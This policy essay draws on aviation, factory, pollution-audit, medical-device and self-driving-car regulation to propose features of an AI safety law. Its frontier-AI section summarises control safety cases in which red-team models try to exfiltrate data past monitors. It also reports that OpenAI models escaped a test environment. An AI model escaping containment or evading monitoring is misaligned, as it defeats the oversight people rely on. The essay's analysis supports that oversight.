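*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, not just the Nimrod's. The safety cases were long, obscure and expensive, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who had never seen the aircraft type wrote them. Nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the aircraft's original safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke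 Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them in a different form. Several of his remedies would translate into the wording of an AI law:

| Problem | Haddon-Cave's remedy | Possible wording for AI |
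| --- | --- | --- |
| The authors set out to show that the aircraft was safe. | Call it a "risk case", and define it as reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP. | "For each severe hazard, state the safeguard, the evidence that it works and the remaining doubt." |
| Outsiders wrote it, and crews had no part in it. | Write it in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. | "Staff who build and run the system shall write the case and may attach objections." |
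| Major hazards disappeared among minor ones. | Make it succinct, proportionate and easy to understand. | "Begin with the most severe hazards, in language the board can follow." |
| Hazards stayed open, and the document then sat on a shelf. | Keep one concise risk case for the aircraft's whole life, with a single risk register. | "No release while a severe hazard is open. Update the register after every incident." |

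The new name is probably the weakest remedy, since a company can fill in a "risk case" as mechanically as a safety case. The new definition helps more because the old military standard required a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that the system was safe, which encouraged authors to collect support for a conclusion they had already reached.

Writing the safety case in-house is harder to copy for AI. For the Nimrod, it meant moving the work from the manufacturer to the military, which flew the aircraft and had its own people on board. A frontier AI developer usually both builds and runs the model, and the people at risk are mostly outside the company. The developer's staff should still write the safety case because they know the system best, but someone else has to judge it.

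Haddon-Cave told the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after his review, has a chapter in its manual on the pitfalls of safety cases.

### Plans that factories did not have to follow

Factories provide better evidence about process requirements, because there are thousands of them and the rules differ by state. In the early 1980s, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Campaigners seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals, so industry negotiated an alternative, which the legislature passed unanimously in 1989.

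Under the Massachusetts law described in *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), a firm must trace how toxic chemicals move through its plant, write a plan to use less of them, and report to the state on its planning. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan meets the law's criteria. The firm does not have to meet any target, or even carry out its own plan. The law therefore tests a process requirement in nearly pure form, since it compels the firm only to look for improvements.

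Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes at manufacturing plants with and without such laws, using data on just over 31,000 plants during the 1990s. Releases of toxic chemicals fell more at the plants that had to plan, which were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. Scholars who cite the study usually put the extra fall at about 30% and say it faded after about six years. Two related studies of pollution prevention plans found smaller effects. Releases were about 12% lower in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* and 11% to 15% lower in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, which covers nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years.

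These results are good evidence against the claim that planning duties only produce paperwork. Some managers apparently did not know how much they could save until the law made them look. But cheap savings run out, and planning can become routine. Either could make the effect fade, and either would be a reason to require a new analysis periodically.

The comparison has two weaknesses. States that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution. Plants also report their own releases to the federal government, so a fall in reported pollution could come partly from changes in how they report. Bennear checked for one such change, plants reporting fewer chemicals. But a company's figures are easier to trust when somebody else also measures the releases.

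AI developers may also have less reason than these factories to act on what they find. A plant manager who finds a way to use less solvent can save the plant money, while a developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a product. A law that requires AI developers to make plans but not to carry them out would therefore probably achieve less than the Massachusetts law did.

### Who pays the auditor

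In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. Before 2009, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, the system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the required samples, which suggests that auditors often did not take all of them.

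Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them to it at random. For two years, those plants had audits on new terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
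- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

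Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found that those auditors had been making up many of their readings. For particulates, the fine solids in smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to comply but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

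Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the old incentives caused the false reports, and that the reform did not just attract more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The dirtiest plants cut the most. They had good reason to, because the Gujarat regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator hadn't acted on them.

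The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show which part had the largest effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Higher pay without rechecks leaves room for bribes. Rechecks alone are weak while the plant still chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

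Several US proposals would have independent verifiers check AI developers, so the same conflict of interest will arise. A law could let the regulator assign the verifier, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second body repeat some of its tests. For a test with a clear result, such as how often a model gives usable instructions for a cyberattack, these measures could work much as they did in Gujarat.

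The rest of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to copy. Errors in smoke readings can be measured, so the researchers based auditors' pay on accuracy. A verifier who judges that a model is unlikely to escape human control may never learn whether the judgement was correct. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model than can sample waste water, and many of the people who assess models have worked for the developers or hope to. Random assignment among three verifiers who all know the companies well would offer much less protection than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year.

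### Safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues propose that a frontier AI developer write a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent reviewer would examine the case, and then the company's board or a regulator would decide. The case would have four parts: the objectives the system has to meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence for that argument, and the scope in which the argument holds.

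A safety case covers one system, while a safety framework applies to all of a developer's models. The safety case must also justify the framework's thresholds. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain why a model in a given risk tier is safe enough to release to the public, not just show that staff had followed the procedure for assigning tiers.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Experts first set "red lines", which are capabilities the model would need to cause one. Evaluators and outside red-teamers then look for signs that the model has crossed a red line. The scope includes a margin for a year of better prompts and tools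 and for a limited amount of further training. Once the developer has used up that margin, it must write a new case.

The sketch is useful mainly for its structure, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim that such a case would be sound. The scope clause makes the control of changes a condition that a regulator can check. The 1 in 10 million figure is much less convincing because, as with aviation's targets, none of the listed evidence could establish a probability that small.

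The main objection is that nobody knows how to make such an argument for a really dangerous model. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, but only until the model gains that capability. The developer then has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use the capability. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can yet do this reliably and that learning how will take substantial new research.

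They reply that developers can already write safety cases for weaker models, which lets developers and reviewers develop methods and train staff before the risks grow. They add that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. If the developer cannot make the argument, the decision-maker has a reason to stop the release.

The part about weaker models quickly became dated. A developer can hardly argue that models like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's test environment lack the ability to hack or to get out of a test. Arguments about safeguards have become necessary sooner than the proposal seemed to imply.

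Researchers have started to work out such arguments. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) argues that an imaginary AI agent working inside an AI company would not manage to smuggle out sensitive data even if it tried. A red team builds models that try to steal data in a copy of the company's systems, and the developer measures how often monitoring and other controls stop them. The argument depends on three claims: the red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer has been cautious in predicting real outcomes from test results.

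*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers misuse by people. In its example, a red team measures how much effort it takes to get past an AI model's safeguards, and the developer uses the result to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter.

Both sketches answer part of the objection, because they break "our safeguards are adequate" into claims that a reviewer can challenge one at a time. They don't show that the claims are true of any real model. The second claim in the control argument looks especially weak after the OpenAI escape, because the containment that failed was part of a test. A developer would need evidence that its containment holds against the model it is about to test, and the developer may not learn of a weakness until the model finds it.

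The strength of the rest of the reply depends on the regulator. "No argument, no release" is a sound rule if someone can and will enforce it against a company with billions of dollars at stake in the launch. If the regulator has too few experts, or expects politicians to overrule it, it will be under pressure to accept whatever the developer can write. A frontier model could then end up with a safety case like the Nimrod's, which might be worse than having none, because the public would think that someone had checked.

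A law could reduce that danger by making refusal the default. The developer would have to wait for written acceptance, and a deadline missed by the regulator would not count as consent. The reviewer would have to name the weakest claim in the argument and explain why it was good enough. The regulator could also approve a narrower release than the developer wanted, such as a trial with a few hundred monitored users, if that is all the evidence supports.

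## Medical devices: approving changes to AI before they are made

An offshore operator in Britain must have the regulator accept a revised safety case before making any major change. This works for a platform, which changes slowly, but the maker of an AI tool that reads X-rays may want to retrain it several times a year as hospitals buy new scanners. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of future changes together with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without asking again. The FDA can allow this partly because it already regulates how makers design, test and correct their devices.

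### Design controls

Makers of medical devices must have a quality management system, with written procedures that FDA inspectors can examine. The rules on design, known as "design controls", cover all devices of moderate or high risk, and low-risk devices that run on software. The maker must:

- plan the design work and assign responsibility for it;
- write a specification based on the device's intended use and its users' needs;
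- hold formal reviews as the design progresses;
- verify that the finished design meets the specification;
- validate the device by testing whether it works for its users, in real or simulated conditions;
- check design changes before putting them into effect;
- keep records of all this work.

Verification and validation catch different mistakes. Suppose the specification for an X-ray tool requires an alert within 60 seconds. The tool may pass verification by meeting that limit, but validation with hospital staff may show that the alert appears on a screen nobody watches at night. More realistic tests with pilots might likewise have exposed the danger in Boeing's MCAS.

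Once the device is on sale, the maker must investigate complaints and other signs of trouble, correct the cause, and check that the correction works. The maker also proposes how accurate an X-ray tool must be, because none of these duties sets a level. If the device carries moderate or high risk, the FDA generally reviews the evidence before sale.

Until 2026 the FDA spelled out these duties in its own regulation. On 2 February 2026 it replaced most of that text with a reference to ISO 13485:2016, an international standard, to match other regulators, as FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* explains. The basic design duties stayed much the same, but two other things changed:

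- Risk management now runs through all the requirements. The old regulation mentioned it explicitly only in the clause on design validation, although an FDA spokesperson told RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, that the agency had always expected it throughout.
- Inspectors can now see a company's internal audits, its audits of suppliers and the minutes of its management reviews, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. This can show whether managers knew about a problem, though it may also make internal auditors less frank.

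The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way to comply, whereas ISO 13485 is now part of the law for US device makers. The FDA's rule names the 2016 edition, so a new edition will not bind them until the FDA amends the rule. That prevents the standards body from changing US law by itself, but it also slows updates.

### Software that changes after approval

The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that device makers generally need a new FDA submission when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can change its answer to any image, even if no one changes the code. A maker that has to apply each time it retrains may prefer to leave an outdated model in use, and the model may then perform worse as scanners and patients change.

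The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. It accepted the first ones in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The official notice of the FDA's guidance in the Federal Register (2024) lists three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes;
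2. the method for developing, validating and releasing them;
3. an assessment of their impact, which covers their benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. The maker can then make any change the plan covers without a new submission, provided it follows the plan's method. Other significant changes still need a new submission. Because the FDA decides before the updated model exists, it has to judge the planned test instead of the results.

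### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tool marks X-rays of adults that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. When the FDA authorised the tool, its sensitivity was 92%, meaning that it marked 92% of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung. Its specificity was 87%, meaning that it correctly left 87% of the others unmarked. The plan has these terms:

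- **Permitted retraining:** The maker may retrain the model on new X-rays of adults. It may not change the model's structure or the tool's purpose.
- **Test data:** The test uses 2,000 X-rays, 400 with a collapsed lung and 1,600 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The training team cannot see them.
- **Minimum results:** Sensitivity must be at least 90% and specificity at least 85%.
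- **If an update misses either minimum:** The maker keeps the current version in use, records the failure and looks for the cause. It may then retrain again under the plan or apply to the FDA.
- **Impact assessment:** The main risk is that images from one large hospital make the tool worse elsewhere. The maker therefore also reports results for each test hospital.

The maker then develops three updates:

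| Update | Collapsed lungs found, of 400 | Other X-rays left unmarked, of 1,600 | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 372 (93%) | 1,392 (87%) | It passes, and the maker may release it. |
| B | 380 (95%) | 1,328 (83%) | It misses the minimum specificity, so the maker may not release it. |
| C, which also reads children's X-rays | 376 (94%) | 1,408 (88%) | The plan does not cover children, so the maker must apply to the FDA. |

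Update B finds more collapsed lungs than the authorised version, but the plan still blocks it. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. Update B would detect six more of those 200 cases than the authorised version, but it would also raise 392 more false alarms. Some hospitals might accept that trade-off, but the maker can't release the update without the FDA's approval.

The two minimums are a performance standard within a process requirement. Such a standard is possible despite the variety of AI systems, because the maker proposes one for a single device and the FDA decides whether it is good enough.

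The example plan has two weaknesses that a regulator should look for. First, it doesn't limit how many times the maker can retry the test. A model with a true sensitivity of only 88% would still, by luck, find at least 360 of the 400 collapsed lungs about 12% of the time. If the maker tested ten such models and the results were independent, the chance that at least one reached the minimum would be about 73%. The plan should require fresh test images after a few failures. Second, the minimums are lower than the authorised tool's results, so an update could make the tool worse and still pass.

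### What recalls and clinical studies show

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a withdrawal from the market.

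| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but much of the gap may have other causes. For example, makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that are software alone. Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences with a statistical model. They estimate that a typical device with no reported problems has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it had none. The ranges of uncertainty, roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, overlap almost completely. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) also found more recalls among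 devices without reported validation. Both studies looked at AI devices on the US market, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A maker that monitors its device closely may find more faults and recall it more often, while a fault that nobody notices leads to no recall.

The finding about users is more directly relevant to design controls. The most commonly reported problem was how people used the device, which affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices, while software faults affected 11. Validation with users should catch many usage problems before sale, so these reports suggest that makers validated some devices too narrowly.

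A law that requires only "a clinical study" could also leave a regulator with very little information to judge a device by. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found published studies for 13 of the same 43 recalled devices. Only four included details of the study's design, and only one gave separate information for men and women.

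Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to a product already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) argues that gaps in evidence can then pass from one device to the next, because the older product may never have had a rigorous clinical test. The other 1,354 devices could still be useful, since a more accurate test often helps when doctors already have an effective treatment for the condition. But a tool could find more collapsed lungs without helping anyone if doctors were already catching the dangerous ones. Design controls and change control plans hold a device to its targets, but someone still has to establish that meeting those targets benefits patients.

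None of these studies compares devices that have change control plans with devices that don't, so the case for the plans rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

### Generative AI

Radiologists can agree on what 2,000 X-rays show, but nobody can list the right answers to everything a patient might ask a chatbot. A US health department spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a device from the company UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that talks to patients through a language model. The disagreement may be about definitions, since UpDoc's device follows a fixed protocol behind the conversation.

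In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that stresses it is neither guidance nor policy. The paper would rate each function by how independently it acts and how serious it would be to rely on a wrong answer. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low in the paper, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the device only gives information. Innolitics also reports that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive.

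Under the proposal, makers would assess a device much as medicine assesses doctors. They would first test the finished device, not just the underlying model, on abilities such as recognising emergencies, staying within its purpose and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. A device couldn't pass just by being cautious, since one that sent everyone to the emergency department would do badly. Makers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device in a hospital with its answers hidden from staff or, if the risk was high enough, by conducting a clinical trial.

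Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that these two stages are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz also objects that the paper doesn't explain how to write a specification for a device with such varied outputs. This is a serious gap because pass marks should come from the specification. One possible answer in the paper is to compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, which would set a pass mark without listing every right answer. However, a device can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a clinician's mistakes affect that clinician's own patients.

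The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring continues and catches failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money. The argument works for errors that staff can spot and correct quickly, but not for a missed stroke, which monitoring would record only after the patient was harmed. Lenz adds that the FDA has endorsed this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

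Under the *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA can let makers supply devices without prior authorisation while they collect data on real patients. It expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four areas of care, including depression and anxiety. One participant, Limbic, offers therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Clinicians must supervise the treatment, and the pilot excludes devices that could seriously endanger patients. The FDA expects makers to apply for normal authorisation afterwards. These limits make the pilot a useful model for releasing other AI systems when the evidence is incomplete.

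Change control is harder when a device runs on another company's model. A change control plan depends on the device maker deciding when to update, but the supplier may alter the model without warning. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help. It also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, though the discussion paper says they have "limited incentive to disclose". A statute could instead require suppliers to announce changes and keep the old version running until device makers have tested the new one.

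RAPS's *GenAI* reports that by November the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. That policy may not cover the chatbots that most people use, because the FDA regulates products according to their intended use. General chatbots such as ChatGPT currently fall outside its control, even when people ask them for medical advice. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. A company that builds a narrow medical tool may therefore face much more scrutiny than one whose chatbot answers the same questions but makes no medical claims. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots however companies market them. To provide that, an AI law would have to define its coverage partly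 by how people use a system, and developers would have to monitor that use.

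## Self-driving vehicles: a legal standard for behaviour and a duty to disclose

The FDA can approve a pass mark for an X-ray tool because the tool has one task, but a self-driving car has to cope with whatever turns up on the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, gives an almost second-by-second account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

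### What the Uber car detected

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
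| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified the woman walking steadily across the road, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the system would slow the car gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

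The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. In the simulations, the car avoided the woman in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the simulated outcomes were much better than the actual one.

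The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to deal with people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had earlier removed the second employee from each car, and it rarely checked the video footage of its operators.

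Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-road, and their training covered this hazard, but the software had no provision for it. A written hazard analysis would have made someone responsible for noticing this gap.

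No law required Uber to have a safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a self-driving car with a person inside. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment, but this was voluntary and NHTSA did not approve or reject the assessments. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review a company's safety plan before granting a permit. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the fatal crash. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

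### Britain makes the company answerable

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility from the person in the driving seat to the company behind the system. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes three stages of oversight. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards. Authorisation then determines whether it can drive itself on British roads, and regulators monitor it once it is in use.

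To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely" and "legally", which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. In deciding what is acceptable, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a published set of principles. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires these principles to aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make British roads safer overall.

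The "careful and competent driver" standard is therefore a target for the minister who writes the principles, and a manufacturer meets it indirectly, by satisfying the minister. The target is also an average, so a car can be safer than human drivers on average but worse at avoiding cyclists. PACTS (2024), a road safety charity, notes that the government planned a fairness principle to address this.

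Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute and financially sound, and ensure that the vehicle keeps passing the self-driving test while it is authorised. If the car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drove. Where no such person is needed, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator handles maintenance and breakdowns.

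The Act would not have prevented the Uber crash, because it authorises finished systems and Uber's was a prototype. British trials depend on a safety driver, who remains liable, and on a voluntary code of practice. Leaving prototypes out of the law matters for AI more widely, since OpenAI's models escaped during testing. A law that takes effect only at release does not cover the period when developers know least about what they have built.

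Very little of the scheme is working yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but in June 2026 the UK government was still consulting on the safety principles. The government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation paper leaves the details of authorisation for a later consultation. It also excludes from the principles the moment when the car hands control back to a person, which other parts of the framework will have to address. The government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation.

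### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully self-driving systems. It held two votes because countries belong to two treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 treaty, which include Britain and Japan, will let a vehicle approved in one of them be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of these countries is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text.

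The regulation for the 1958 countries is not in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it would take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

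*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes the standard: a self-driving vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver and pose no unreasonable risk to anyone on the road. Four duties on manufacturers support this standard. The last column of this table applies these duties to the Uber crash.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | What it might have caught at Uber |
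| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety management system | Find and control risks over the system's whole life, and submit to audits | The missing safety plan, and software that ignored a hazard in the training course |
| Safety case | Show with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | The untested claim that a lone operator would step in within a second |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads | A person crossing mid-road at night with a bicycle |
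| Monitoring | Track performance in use, report incidents and record safety data | Operators who regularly looked away |

A safety management system is the part of a company's quality management that deals with hazards. The safety case comes from the offshore industry and has the weaknesses that the Nimrod inquiry exposed. Requiring an audit of the company as well as a safety case for the vehicle should help, because an auditor can ask staff whether they recognise the safety case.

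Most of the text is about process, although Gardner calls the approach performance-based. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Authorities can still run their own tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that under the draft they could demand audits or more testing if they found the manufacturer's evidence unconvincing.

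### What Cruise left out

Monitoring only works if the company tells the regulator what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The software was designed to move the taxi out of traffic after a side impact, and it had misclassified this collision as one.

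Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging that followed. The department learned about it from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they wanted officials to see it for themselves in the video. The firm did not find that they had intended to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

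Cruise's written report is harder to excuse because it did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. NHTSA requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving, and Cruise filed this first report within a day. State laws on frontier AI also set deadlines for incident reports, and the Cruise case shows that a company can meet a deadline and still omit the worst part of the incident.

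The penalties came from several places:

- California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500.
- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million and put it under closer supervision.
- The US Justice Department charged it with filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted this in November 2024 and paid $500,000 in a deal that deferred prosecution.

These add up to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive resigned within a month, the company dismissed other executives and about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

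The discovery depended on luck, because two agencies happened to compare the different accounts they had received. A better rule would give the regulator the complete recording automatically after any serious crash, so that it didn't have to rely on a company's description or a video call. The UN regulation partly does this by requiring vehicles to store safety data and make it available for oversight. An AI law could likewise require developers to keep the logs of a serious incident and give the regulator all of them.

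### Prison for withholding safety information

The UK Act makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or to withhold such information when it has a duty to provide it. The duty covers applications for authorisation as well as reports about vehicles already on the road. The company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. It must nominate an individual to answer for its information, and that person can also be prosecuted. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence in which someone dies or is seriously injured.

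Cruise's conduct shows why withholding information has to be an offence in its own right. Cruise's staff showed nothing false at the meetings, so a law against lying might not have covered their silence. The threat of prison also addresses a weakness in fines. A company with billions at stake can treat a fine as a cost and pass it on to shareholders, but a named manager would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

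The main objection is that fear of prosecution makes people less candid. Engineers may avoid writing down doubts, and lawyers may strip reports to the minimum. Transport regulators have long dealt with this by investigating causes separately from blame. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in claims for damages. The UK Act sets up similar inspectors for self-driving vehicles. People can help prevent the next crash by describing their mistakes to these inspectors, but they still risk prison if they hide them from the regulator. An AI law that copied only the offences would leave out what encourages engineers to talk.

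Nobody has tested the British offences in court. The due diligence defence could prove generous, since a large company can usually show that it had a compliance procedure and that someone failed to follow it.

### What a driving test would miss

The simpler alternative is a fixed test, in which an examiner passes or fails the car on a set course. Uber's car might well have passed, since it could stop at lights, change lanes and recognise pedestrians, and its fleet had completed the same loop tens of thousands of times. No pedestrian had been killed or injured on that stretch of road in ten years, so the road's accident history gave no warning either.

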